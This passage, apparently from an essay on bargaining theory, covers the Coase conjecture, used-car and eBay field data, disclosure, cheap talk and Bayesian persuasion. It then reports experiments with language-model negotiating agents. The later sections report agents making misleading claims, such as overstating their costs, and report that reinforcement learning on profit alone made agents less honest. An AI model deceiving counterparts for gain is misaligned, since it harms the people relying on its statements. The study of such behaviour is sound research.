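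A wait of that length therefore convinces the seller, and the buyer gets its price of 30. With a patience value *d* of 0.9 per round, the wait is slightly more than three rounds. The buyer who needs the good less is in the stronger position, but can prove this only by waiting until two-sevenths of the surplus is lost. The argument works only if the buyer with more to gain loses more by waiting. If every buyer lost the same fixed sum each round, the seller could not tell the two kinds of buyer apart by their willingness to wait, since both would save the same 20. The buyer must also be able to delay the deal without the seller making new offers in the meantime.

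### The Coase conjecture

Suppose again that the good costs the seller nothing, and that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller with one final offer would ask for 0.50, sell half the time and earn 0.25 on average. But a seller who can keep making new offers will want to try a lower price after one fails. The buyer expects this and waits for the lower price, so the seller has to start below 0.50.

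If both sides have the same patience value *d* and the seller makes all the offers, the opening price in the standard equilibrium is *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the square root of 1 − *d*. The price is 0.50 when *d* = 0, which amounts to a single offer, 0.24 when *d* = 0.9, and 0.09 when *d* = 0.99. When *d* is 0.9, a buyer with a value of 0.76 is just willing to accept the opening price, and buyers with lower values wait. The buyer at 0.76 would gain 0.52 by accepting now. Waiting one round for a price of 0.18 would bring a gain of 0.58, which is also worth 0.52 today.

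As the rounds get shorter, *d* approaches 1, the opening price falls towards the most that the lowest-value buyer would pay, and the sale happens almost at once. Ronald Coase proposed this in 1972 for a monopolist selling a durable good, and economists call it the Coase conjecture. Making all the offers then gains an uninformed seller almost nothing. The seller would do better with a reputation for never cutting prices or a rule against cutting them.

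The result holds only if the seller cannot commit to a price, can revise its offers quickly and any number of times, and has a known cost, and if the buyer's value does not change while they bargain. When the lowest possible value is no higher than the seller's cost, as in this example, the result also requires that buyers respond only to the current price. Otherwise, in some equilibria the seller keeps its price high because a single cut would lead buyers to expect further cuts.

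Delay returns when both sides have private information. In the model in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1984), neither party can commit to leaving and neither knows at first whether a deal is worthwhile. They have to learn something about each other before they can agree, and trade often comes only after costly delay.

### Used cars and eBay

Larsen could estimate how many failed negotiations might have ended in a deal that benefited both sides, which is rarely possible with field data. He studied wholesale auctions in the United States, where dealers, banks and rental companies sell used cars to dealers. The seller sets a secret minimum price, and if the highest bid falls short of it, the highest bidder can negotiate with the seller, usually by telephone through the auction house. Larsen's data covered about 265,000 attempted sales at six auction houses between 2007 and 2010, and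 included every offer and counter-offer made by phone.

He estimated buyers' values for the cars from the auction bids, and used sellers' first responses to put limits on theirs. A seller who accepts $6,000 values the car at no more than that, and one who breaks off the talks at that offer values it at no less. He did not have to assume that the parties were playing a particular equilibrium.

Negotiations over cars sold by dealers failed about 35% of the time, and in roughly half of those failures the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The lost deals were worth between 17% and 23% of the possible gains. For cars sold by banks, rental companies and other large institutions, the loss was between 12% and 20%.

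Very little of this loss was the unavoidable kind in the theorem. In the dealers' sample, the best possible procedure would have lost 9 to 59 dollars per negotiation, while the actual bargaining lost 422 to 1,139 dollars. The unavoidable part is small because a buyer who has outbid everyone else usually values the car well above the seller's limit. A deal that would benefit both sides existed in more than 80% of these pairs, compared with half in the uniform example. When Larsen replaced the highest bidder with a random one in his calculations, the loss rose to between 39% and 45%, and still almost none of it was unavoidable.

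Larsen suggests several reasons for the avoidable part of the loss. The parties may have settled into one of the less efficient equilibria, or alternating offers may be a wasteful procedure in this market no matter how people play. The theoretically best procedure would also be hard to run, because everyone would need to know how values are distributed and understand why honesty is in their interest. He cannot separate these explanations with his data. He also did not model what happens after a failed negotiation, so some of the gains he counts as lost may have come later, when the seller offered the car again.

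He also estimates that the outcome depends on which side has the power to make a final offer. If the seller had that power, the parties would realise nearly all the gains possible under the best procedure. If the buyer had it, the seller's average gain would fall from at least $1,171 to about $365, and the share of negotiations ending in a sale would fall from 65% to between 27% and 61%.

Bargaining between consumers also often fails or takes time. Sellers on eBay can invite offers below their listed price. Each side can then make up to three offers and has 48 hours to reply to each one, according to *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018) studied 88 million such listings in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, of which more than 25 million led to bargaining. They found that one-third of the negotiations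 ended in immediate agreement, as models without private information predict, and most of the others ended in delayed agreement or none.

Those figures do not separate the failed pairs that could have gained from a deal from those that could not. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2025) estimates limits on what eBay's buyers and sellers were willing to accept, using the weak assumption that people accept or refuse offers rationally. For the median product, 37% of negotiations ended in impasse even when the buyer valued the good more than the seller did. The corresponding figure for dealers' used cars, calculated from Larsen's estimates, is between 21% and 26%. Both figures count deals, not dollars, so if the deals that fail on eBay are mostly those with little to gain, as in the uniform example, the share of the surplus lost there is lower than 37%.

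Larsen cites a study by Attila Ambrus and colleagues that estimated a similar loss, 14%, in ransom negotiations with Mediterranean pirates. The stakes there were much higher, and only one side had private information.

### Language models with a private demand forecast

Liang and Xu's experiment with language-model agents is closer to the theory of one-sided private information than to the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem. The seller could produce each unit for 30 dollars and the buyer could resell it for 60. The buyer knew whether average demand would be 80 units or 40, but the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. They had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Both sides knew that a deal could benefit them both even if demand was low, so the theorem's condition about overlapping ranges did not hold, and theory predicts an agreement every time.

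It also predicts how the buyer's level of demand should be revealed. If the seller makes the first offer, a buyer with high demand should accept it, while a buyer with low demand should refuse it and make a counter-offer in the second round, so the short delay reveals which type the buyer is. If the buyer makes the first offer, that offer should already depend on its demand, and the seller should accept it at once.

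Private information rarely blocked deals in the main experiment, where the agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations. Ignoring delay, they realised 95.4% of the possible surplus. Failed negotiations accounted for only about one percentage point of the shortfall, and poorly chosen terms accounted for most of the rest. Liang and Xu found that a third of the surplus was lost overall, so most of the loss came from delay. In theory, the delay that private information required should have wasted less than 4%.

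Their opening offers help explain the extra rounds. Buyers who opened proposed an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, which revealed their demand much as theory predicts. Sellers who opened proposed an average of 60.5 units, almost exactly halfway between the two levels of demand, which suits neither kind of buyer. Buyers with high demand posed as buyers with low demand in about 14% of their turns in an average negotiation. They did so least when they were impatient, although theory predicts that they would do it most then.

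The agents also split the surplus more evenly than theory predicts, as Anbarci and Feltovich's volunteers did. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer got 40% of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. When the seller was the much less patient side, the buyer got 71%, compared with a predicted 91%.

How much the delay matters in practice depends on how much value is lost in each round. The instructions gave some agents a *d* of only 0.4, although exchanging offers takes them seconds. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test. When they removed discounting from the instructions, the average negotiation lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, and the surplus realised before counting delay did not change significantly.

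No people played this game, so the comparison with human bargainers is indirect. Liang and Xu cite experiments by Davis and Hyndman (2021) in which people with private information agreed at high rates and with limited delay. They also cite Kirshner and colleagues (2026), who found language-model agents more inclined to agree than people. Used-car dealers fail to agree far more often than these agents did, but some pairs of dealers have no deal that would benefit both.

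An earlier experiment left that possibility open. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargained without knowing each other's limits. They traded about 92% of the time, above a ceiling of about 74% from related theoretical models. This does not contradict the theory, because the ceiling assumes that each party has some idea of how the other's limit is distributed, and these agents did not.

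In Liang and Xu's experiment, buyers, the better-informed side, were also more likely than sellers to accept a contract that lost them money. They did so in 5.1% of negotiations, compared with 1.4% for sellers, although both had been instructed to refuse such contracts. Almost all of these cases involved the weakest models. Liang and Xu suggest that the buyer had the harder calculation because it had to work out how many units it could expect to sell, while the seller only had to compare the payment with its production cost.

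## Does giving the parties more information help?

Telling the parties more about each other often helps, because private information can block deals that would benefit both sides, as Myerson and Satterthwaite proved. But it can also leave both parties worse off, or harm one party more than it helps the other.

### One decision-maker and several

A person who decides alone, and always makes the best choice given what they know, cannot lose by learning more. The statistician David Blackwell gave the classic analysis in 1953. Someone who hears a weather forecast can still dress as they would have without it, so the forecast either improves their choice or makes no difference.

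The argument fails when other people respond to the same information. Suppose one farmer harvests 100 sacks in a wet year and none in a dry one, a neighbour harvests the reverse, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. If they agree before the season to share the harvest, each is sure of 50 sacks. But if an accurate forecast comes out before they agree, the farmer expecting a good year will refuse to share. The total harvest is still 100 sacks, but each farmer now faces an even chance of getting all or none of it, which is worse for anyone who dislikes risk. A farmer cannot restore the agreement by ignoring the forecast, because the neighbour has heard it too.

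Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) concluded that a community trading in perfect markets should pay an outsider nothing to tell everyone at once which future state of the world will occur. A person who learned this alone could profit from it, but only at the expense of their trading partners. *Social value of homo economicus* (2009), a short commentary that quotes the passage, objects that this conclusion contradicts common sense and experience. But the conclusion applies to a community that can only exchange what it already has. If farmers could plant a different crop after hearing the forecast, they could harvest more, and the forecast would be worth paying for.

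### What silence gives away

A party that can prove what it says may end up disclosing facts it would rather keep private. Suppose every used car has an inspection score from 1 to 10, all scores are equally likely, and each point adds $1,000 to the car's value. The seller can show the score or withhold it, but cannot change it. Buyers pay what they expect the car to be worth.

1. If no seller shows the report, buyers pay $5,500 for any car. Sellers with a score of 6 or more do better by showing it.
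2. Buyers then infer that a car without a report scores 5 or less, and pay $3,000. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 now do better by showing theirs.
3. The remaining cars are worth $2,000 on average, so the seller with a 3 discloses, and then the seller with a 2.

Only the seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by disclosing, and buyers treat every missing report as a 1. Economists call this unravelling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot misreport it, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. In equilibrium the buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument that year in a paper on warranties. Milgrom's result requires that disclosure costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman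 is withholding something. If some cars have no report, a seller with a bad report can pretend not to have one.

The same reasoning could expose a buyer's reservation price, the most they would pay. If buyers could prove this limit and sellers charged more to buyers with higher limits, the buyers with the lowest limits would prove theirs, and sellers would assume that anyone who refused had a high limit. In practice the limit is hard to prove, since a bank statement shows only how much money the buyer has.

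In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple disclosure game in the laboratory. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average, so withholding looks like a sensible response to trusting receivers. For example, if car buyers paid $3,000 whenever they saw no report, sellers with a score of 1 or 2 would profit by withholding their reports.

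The 2015 working paper *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* proposes that businesses volunteer so little information about quality because customers are not suspicious enough of silence. An article on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. A right to ask for proof does little to help customers who draw no conclusion when the seller fails to provide it.

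### Knowing the other side's prize

Information can also change a deal when it should make no difference to the terms. One of the four conditions behind Nash's bargaining solution is that the units used to measure a party's gains do not affect the result. Roth and Malouf tested this in an experiment published in 1979, which they describe in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982). Pairs of volunteers at computer terminals bargained over how to divide lottery tickets. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize, and neither player won anything if they failed to agree. In one game the prizes were $1.25 for one player and $3.75 for the other. Since each player wins either their own prize or nothing, Nash's solution predicts an equal split of the tickets whatever the prizes are and however the players feel about risk.

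When each player knew only their own prize, the players split the tickets almost equally. When both knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got roughly 67% of the tickets on average, 34.6 percentage points more than the other player. This made their expected winnings more equal, though a 75% to 25% split would have been needed to make them fully equal. It also lowered the pair's combined expected winnings from about $2.50 to about $2.07, because more tickets went to the player with less to win.

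In their 1982 experiment, Roth and Malouf replaced the tickets with chips worth 1 cent each to one player and 3 cents each to the other. When both players knew both values, the player with the 1-cent chips received about 42 more chips than the other. When each knew only their own value, the average difference was about 2. These players still tended to take equal numbers of chips even when one player could gain two chips for each one the other gave up. People seem to have looked for an equal split in both experiments, and what they knew affected whether they tried to equalise tickets, chips or money.

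The effect also depends on who has the information. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) separated the effects of giving particular facts to particular bargainers. Some effects depended on whether a fact was common knowledge, meaning that both bargainers know it, know that the other knows it, and so on.

### Ten models and three markets

A principal who uses a language-model agent has to decide what to tell it. A buyer who hopes to pay $500 but could pay $1,000 needs the agent to know both figures, so that it can judge when to walk away. The seller's agent could use the second figure to demand a higher price. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested how such knowledge changes deals between agents. They used ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and gave them three levels of information:

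| Market | Least | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents exchange two goods | Own values | Also which good the other prefers | Also the other's exact values |
| A buyer and a seller bargain over one item | Own limit | Also that a price exists at which both gain | Both limits |
| Three buyers and three sellers in an auction | Own limit | Also the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs | Everyone's exact limit |

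In the main experiments, each model dealt with copies of itself and had instructions to maximise its own gain. The markets and rules stayed the same while the information changed. There were 90 exchanges of goods per model and information level, with up to eight messages each. The 15 single-item sales had limits of two, four or six messages, and each sale ran once with the seller opening and once with the buyer opening. In the 30 auctions, every participant named one price without seeing the other prices.

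Erdogan and colleagues measured both the opportunities that the agents found and how much they gained from them. Realised performance, *W*, is the share of the largest possible total gain that the agents obtained. Candidate quality, *Q*, is the score of the best offer that either agent made, counting only offers that would have left neither side worse off than no deal. In auctions, *Q* is the share the agents would have obtained if every profitable pair formed by ranking bids and asks had traded. The gap *L* = *Q* − *W* is the part of the opportunity that the agents found but did not realise.

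The total gain from a single-item sale is the same at any price, so there *W* measures agreement and balance with a rescaled Nash product:

*W* = 4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)²,

where *v* is the buyer's value, *c* the seller's cost and *p* the price. An equal split scores 1 and an impasse scores 0. In the original rice sale, with limits of 1.00 and 2.00, a price of 1.20 would score 0.64.

### How exact values can shrink a trade

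An agent can use exact knowledge to raise its own gain while lowering the total, as an example with values from the experiment's design shows. Agent A holds two units of good X and one of Y, and values each X at 40 and each Y at 60. Agent B holds one X and two Y, and values each X at 90 and each Y at 10.

| A gives | B gives | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One X | One Y | 20 | 80 | 100 |
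| Two X | Two Y | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| One X | Two Y | 80 | 70 | 150 |

In conversations that Erdogan and colleagues selected as an illustration, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents with these holdings made the first exchange at the least level of information, the second at the coarse level and the third at the full level. If A knows only that B prefers X, it cannot tell whether B would give two Y for one X, because a partner that valued X at 55 and Y at 45 would lose 35 by doing so. With exact values, A can see that B would still gain 70. A's second X is worth 40 to A and 90 to B, so the total is 50 lower if A keeps it. With money, B could buy that X for 60 and both would gain, but these agents could only barter.

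Across all 90 markets, exact values helped some models and hurt others. Claude Sonnet 5's gains rose from 72.1% of the maximum with coarse information to 85.6% with full information, and GPT-6 Luna's rose from 68.9% to 79.0%. GPT-6 Sol's gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8%, and GPT-5.1's fell from 97.2% to 88.4%. These two models already got nearly all the possible gains from knowing which good the other side preferred, so exact values could add little.

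Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it increases the proposer's gain but reduces both the other side's gain and the total. In markets where B had more opportunity to make extractive counteroffers, GPT-6 Sol's agents averaged 0.63 per negotiation with coarse information and 1.50 with full information. B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the possible total, while A's fell by 22.5. GPT-6 Luna's agents also made more extractive counteroffers with full information, but their total gain still rose because their proposals improved.

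The instructions may have encouraged agents to extract more from each other. They told agents who were given exact values to calculate the other side's gain from every serious candidate deal, and said that equal gains were not an objective. When a third copy of the model acted as mediator, with instructions to maximise the total gain, exact values brought the result close to the maximum.

Exact values were more useful when there were more goods to exchange. With ten goods, they improved the best proposals of all ten models and the realised gains of nine. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. These tests used only six basic markets, each run twice with the goods' names swapped, and adding goods also changed which trades were possible. Conversation could replace some of the missing information. When the message limit rose from two to twelve, GPT-5.1's gains increased by 30.6 points with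 the least information but by only 2.8 with full information.

### Bargaining over one price

With up to six messages, full rather than coarse information raised the average score of seven models in the single-item sales and lowered it for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, while Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17 because its agents divided the surplus so unequally. They reached agreement in 80% of negotiations with coarse information. With full information they agreed in all of them, and since every sale could benefit both sides, they realised the entire surplus.

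The party that opened got most of the benefit. With full information and six messages, Grok 4.7's sellers took 98.7% of the surplus when they opened and 17.4% when the buyer did. This is close to what theory predicts for self-interested bargainers. Delay carried no penalty and the opener could make the last offer, so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium the opener takes almost everything. With two messages the sale becomes an ultimatum game, and GPT-5.1's sellers took 97.3% of the surplus when they opened with full information, counting only completed deals. People usually refuse demands that large. For several other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, longer conversations made deals under full information much more equal.

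A party that can only accept or refuse gains little from knowing the other side's limit. When sellers made the only offer, exact information increased their average gain for all ten models, compared with coarse information. For nine of the ten models, giving exact information to the sellers alone did not make them better off when buyers made the only offer.

Full information also prevented some mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 8 of 90 negotiations with the least information and 5 of 90 with coarse information, but never with full information. One buyer that valued the item at 41.40 tried to accept 55, although it had concluded in its private reasoning that it should refuse. The experiment's safeguards blocked these deals.

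### Naming a price in an auction

The losses were largest in the auctions. Claude Opus 5.5's gains fell from 94.6% of the maximum with coarse information to 64.1% with full information, and Grok 4.7's fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. Gains fell for every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash, though Claude Sonnet 5 lost only 1.6 points. Candidate quality stayed above 99% for all ten models, so the auctions still matched the right buyers with the right sellers.

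The matched pairs failed to trade because the buyer bid less than the seller asked. Suppose a buyer values the item at 80 and a seller's cost is 40. If both know this, the buyer may bid 45 in the hope of a bargain while the seller asks for 75. With no chance to talk first or revise their prices, they miss out on a combined gain of 40. With full information, sellers set prices further above their costs in every model's auctions, and buyers bid further below their values in all but Gemini 3.7 Flash's.

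Most of the damage occurred in markets where even the least valuable efficient trade offered a large gain, which gave both sides more room to ask for too much. Where that gain was small, several models completed more trades with full information.

### Pairs of different models

Erdogan and colleagues also paired GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3 with one another. In single-item sales with a surplus of at most 15, full information raised the scores of all six pairings by 7.7 to 77.7 points on a scale of 100. When the surplus was above 35, full information lowered the scores of the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 by 13.3 to 28.4 points and raised those of the other three by 1.7 to 8.8. In auctions, all six pairings did worse overall with full information.

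Buyers and sellers can easily miss a small surplus when neither knows the other's limit. In one negotiation in the lowest-information condition, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.40 said that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The GPT-5.1 buyer, which valued the item at 26.60, then reasoned that the seller's cost was probably above 25. It made a last offer of 26, which the seller refused, although a deal at that price would have benefited both. Erdogan and colleagues caution that this example does not show that the seller intended to deceive or that its false claim caused the impasse.

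All the models ran with low reasoning effort, and the experiments did not measure how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary between runs. A second run could easily reverse a difference as small as Claude Sonnet 5's 1.6 points in the auctions, but is much less likely to reverse the falls of 30 points or more for Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

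## How can one party manipulate another that knows its motives?

In one of the failed sales that Erdogan and colleagues recorded, the buyer took the seller's overstated costs seriously, even though buyers know that sellers want a higher price and so have reason to doubt such claims. Economists have two main models of how far a party can influence someone who understands its motives. In cheap talk, the party can say anything, true or false, while in Bayesian persuasion it has to report honestly but can choose what evidence to produce.

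### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses messages from a better-informed sender to a receiver whose decision affects both. Suppose a fertiliser supplier has tested a farmer's soil and knows how much fertiliser it needs. Before the test, any amount from 0 to 100 kilograms was equally likely. The farmer wants to buy exactly the amount needed, while the supplier wants the farmer to buy 10 kilograms more. This gap is the supplier's bias, 0.1 of the range, and the farmer knows about it. Sending a message costs nothing, and the farmer cannot check whether it is true.

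Exact figures do not work here. If the farmer believed them, the supplier would add 10 kilograms. If the farmer then subtracted 10, the supplier would add 20, and so on. But the supplier can honestly say whether the need is "low" or "high" if the dividing line, *c*, is in the right place:

1. After "low", the farmer knows that the need is between 0 and *c*, and buys the middle amount, *c*/2. After "high", the farmer buys (*c* + 100)/2.
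2. A supplier whose test result is exactly *c* wants to sell *c* + 10. This supplier must find the two messages equally good, so *c* + 10 has to be halfway between the two purchases, at *c*/2 + 25.
3. Solving *c* + 10 = *c*/2 + 25 gives *c* = 30.

The farmer therefore buys 15 kilograms after "low" and 65 after "high". If the soil needs 20, the supplier wants to sell 30. That is closer to 15 than to 65, so the supplier truthfully says "low".

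With a bias of *B* kilograms, the dividing line is at 50 − 2*B*. It reaches zero when the bias is 25, a quarter of the range. At that bias or above, the farmer learns nothing from any message and buys 50 kilograms whatever the supplier says. A third message, such as "medium", is possible only if the bias is below about 8.3.

In the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) works through the general case and points out that the words themselves don't matter, so the supplier could use the names of two football teams. There is also always an equilibrium in which the sender talks at random and the receiver ignores the message. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that equilibria of this kind exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

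The farmer buys 50 kilograms of fertiliser on average, which is also what the soil needs on average, so the supplier's bias does not increase its average sales. But the farmer misses the right amount by 14.5 kilograms on average, compared with 25 without any advice and zero if the supplier could prove its test result. The supplier also loses from this imprecision. Sobel and Crawford show that, under certain assumptions, both sides would choose the equilibrium with the most messages if they could choose before the sender learned the facts. In that equilibrium, the receiver does better when the two sides' interests are closer.

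Cheap talk is most useful when nobody gains by lying. Dean gives the example of villagers who can catch their prey only if all of them hunt. Each privately knows how hard hunting would be for them, and for a few the burden may outweigh their share of the catch. If they can't talk, nobody hunts, because each fears someone else will stay at home. If they first say "yes" or "no", they can hunt whenever everyone says "yes", and no one has a reason to lie. When haggling over a price, by contrast, any seller wants to seem to have high costs, unless the claim might drive the buyer away.

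### Bayesian persuasion

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) considers a sender who cannot lie about the evidence or hide it, but can decide how to gather it. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and by law has to report the full result. The judge knows how the investigation works.

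With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, the judge convicts 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Incriminating result | Clearing result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

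An incriminating result makes guilt and innocence equally likely, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, and half of those convicted are innocent. The judge reasons correctly and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, the same as by acquitting everyone without an investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits from the evidence. Whether the prosecutor has manipulated the judge, in the sense of steering the judge's choice in a way that leaves the judge worse off, depends on the baseline, as it does with coercion. The judge does no worse than with no investigation, but makes 30 more mistakes per 100 cases than with a perfect one.

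The prosecutor can win only so many convictions, because a rational judge's beliefs must average out to the original 30%. Here the judge is 50% sure of guilt in 60% of cases and sure of innocence in the rest, and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the judge required 90% certainty, the prosecutor could get convictions in at most a third of cases, since 0.3/0.9 is one-third. About 3 of every 33 people convicted would then be innocent. A receiver who insists on stronger evidence can therefore force the sender to produce it.

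Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the model to lobbying groups that fund studies and to sellers who offer free trials. In general, the sender gains if the receiver would not already do what the sender wants and would not change their decision if their beliefs were slightly different. The judge meets both conditions, since the judge would also acquit at a 29% or 31% chance of guilt.

The assumption that the prosecutor reports honestly is essential. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes it. In its example, a central bank usually publishes its official report but sometimes releases whatever message the country's leader wants, and companies cannot tell which has happened. In the courtroom, suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the prosecutor replaces a clearing result with an incriminating one. Four more innocent defendants then get incriminating results, so only 30 of 64 such results are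 correct and the judge stops convicting. The prosecutor can restore the 60% conviction rate by ordering a more accurate investigation. If the chance of tampering exceeds three in seven, even a perfect investigation will not persuade the judge to convict.

### Credulous and inattentive receivers

Both models assume that receivers fully account for the sender's motives. If a judge noticed only the result of an investigation, and not how the prosecutor obtained it, the prosecutor could order an investigation that incriminates everybody and win every case.

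A farmer who believes the supplier can make smaller errors than one who understands its motives. The credulous farmer gets exact figures and buys 10 kilograms too much every time, while the farmer who understands the supplier's motives gets only vague advice and is wrong by 14.5 kilograms on average. With a bias of 40, however, the credulous farmer would be wrong by 40 kilograms every time, while one who ignored the supplier would be wrong by 25 on average. Telling clients about an adviser's conflict of interest can therefore protect them from inflated advice but also make the advice they get less precise.

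People also seem to lie less than the cheap-talk model assumes. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places lying between two extremes: cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and verifiable disclosure, where a party can withhold information but cannot lie. In between, a party can lie but faces some penalty, such as a guilty conscience. The paper cites experiments by Uri Gneezy (2005) and others in which people were averse to lying.

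In Gneezy's experiment, one volunteer (the sender) knew how two options would divide some money and told another (the receiver) which option would earn the receiver more. Many senders told the truth although a lie would have earned them more, and fewer lied when the lie would cost the receiver a lot. Most receivers followed the advice, but they did not know the payoffs, so they could not tell that the sender had a reason to mislead them.

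Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang (2006) tested Sobel and Crawford's model more closely, in an experiment where both players knew exactly how their interests differed. Senders still revealed more than the model predicts, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. Messages became less informative as the players' interests differed more, as the model predicts. A dislike of lying could explain the senders' behaviour, but people may also find it hard to work out what the other player expects them to do.

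### Misleading agents that gained little

Language-model agents seem less reluctant to mislead. In the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a buyer and a seller negotiated for up to six rounds. In each round, both sent a message and named a price at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the bid reached the ask. Each agent knew its own limit, which was the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept. In the four conditions, both agents, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither also knew the other's limit. An agent that did not know the other's limit knew the range it came from. For rice, the seller's limit was between 1.20 and 2.10 dollars and the buyer's between 2.10 and 3.00, so a deal could always benefit both.

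GPT-5.2 acted as judge and scored the agents' honesty on the scale from 0 to 4 described earlier, where 1 means misleading but technically true. It also scored credulity, from 0 for ignoring everything the other side claims, through 2 for evaluating claims critically, to 4 for trusting them even against one's own interest. These are the averages when only one side knew both limits:

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share | Informed seller's honesty | Buyer's credulity | Uninformed seller's share | Informed buyer's honesty | Seller's credulity |
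|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 1.09 | 2.58 | 68% | 1.02 | 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 1.04 | 2.28 | 64% | 1.01 | 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 1.20 | 2.25 | 62% | 1.16 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 1.13 | 2.31 | 67% | 1.26 | 2.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 1.25 | 2.48 | 64% | 1.23 | 2.69 |

The informed agents misled the uninformed ones, who were somewhat credulous, yet the uninformed side took the larger share with every model. In every condition, at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal. When neither side knew the other's limit, most agents were more sceptical, with average credulity scores between 1.44 and 2.05. Claude Opus 4.7's sellers in that condition were the least honest, with an honesty score of 0.96. One of them stated a minimum price about a dollar above its real one.

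Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the result to anchoring, in which an early figure pulls later ones towards it. They argue that the informed side's claims are not credible enough to move the price, but that the uninformed side can move it with an ambitious opening price, which involves no claim to doubt. Some agents did try to use anchors. In a sale of bread where neither side knew the other's limit, the seller wrote in its private notes that it planned to open high and concede slowly, and the buyer wrote that it planned to open low.

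But the experiment varied what the agents knew, not their opening prices, so it cannot separate anchoring from the simpler possibility that knowing the other side's limit hurt the informed agents just by making their first demands more modest. Suppose the rice seller's limit is 1.65 and the buyer's is 2.55. A seller who knows the buyer's limit has no reason to ask for more than 2.55. A buyer who does not know the seller's limit may start at 1.20, because some sellers would accept that. If both then concede at the same speed, they meet at about 1.88 and the buyer gets 75% of the surplus. The same arithmetic predicts an equal split when both sides know the limits or neither does. Buyers did get about half when both knew, and 40 to 53% when neither did.

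The rules also gave the informed side few ways to use its advantage. It could not make a take-it-or-leave-it offer or prove its position by waiting, because waiting carried no penalty until the rounds ran out. Because the price was the midpoint, asking for 10 cents more raised it by only 5. Preliminary tests with alternating offers gave similar results, which suggests that midpoint pricing was not the main cause. All ten goods cost a few dollars at most, and the models may already have had estimates of what rice or bread should cost. Their estimates for a used machine or a company may be much less reliable.

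The credulity scores are hard to interpret, since the agents that scored as credulous also took most of the surplus. A buyer can politely accept a seller's story and still bid low. Comparing the models also cannot show whether honesty increases an agent's share of the surplus, because each model bargained with itself and almost always reached a deal, so its average share over both roles had to be about half. All five models earned about that much, while their average honesty across conditions ranged from 1.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 to about 1.36 for three of the others. Pairing honest agents with dishonest ones would be a better test.

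### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, and included no term for honesty. The researchers tried two training methods and compared trained and untrained agents on the same sales, about 320 per condition.

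Training the buyer alone lowered the price by 45% of the surplus when the buyer knew both limits, and lowered the buyer's honesty score by about 0.35. Training the seller alone with one method raised the price by 35% of the surplus and lowered the seller's honesty score by 0.44. The other method raised the price by 47% of the surplus and lowered the seller's honesty score by 0.72.

Sellers trained with the more aggressive method charged an average price above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyers went from earning 63% of the surplus to losing 3%. These sellers also drove away more buyers, reducing the share of negotiations that ended in a deal by 28 percentage points. As a result, their own earnings rose by only 18% of the surplus, compared with 31% for sellers trained with the milder method.

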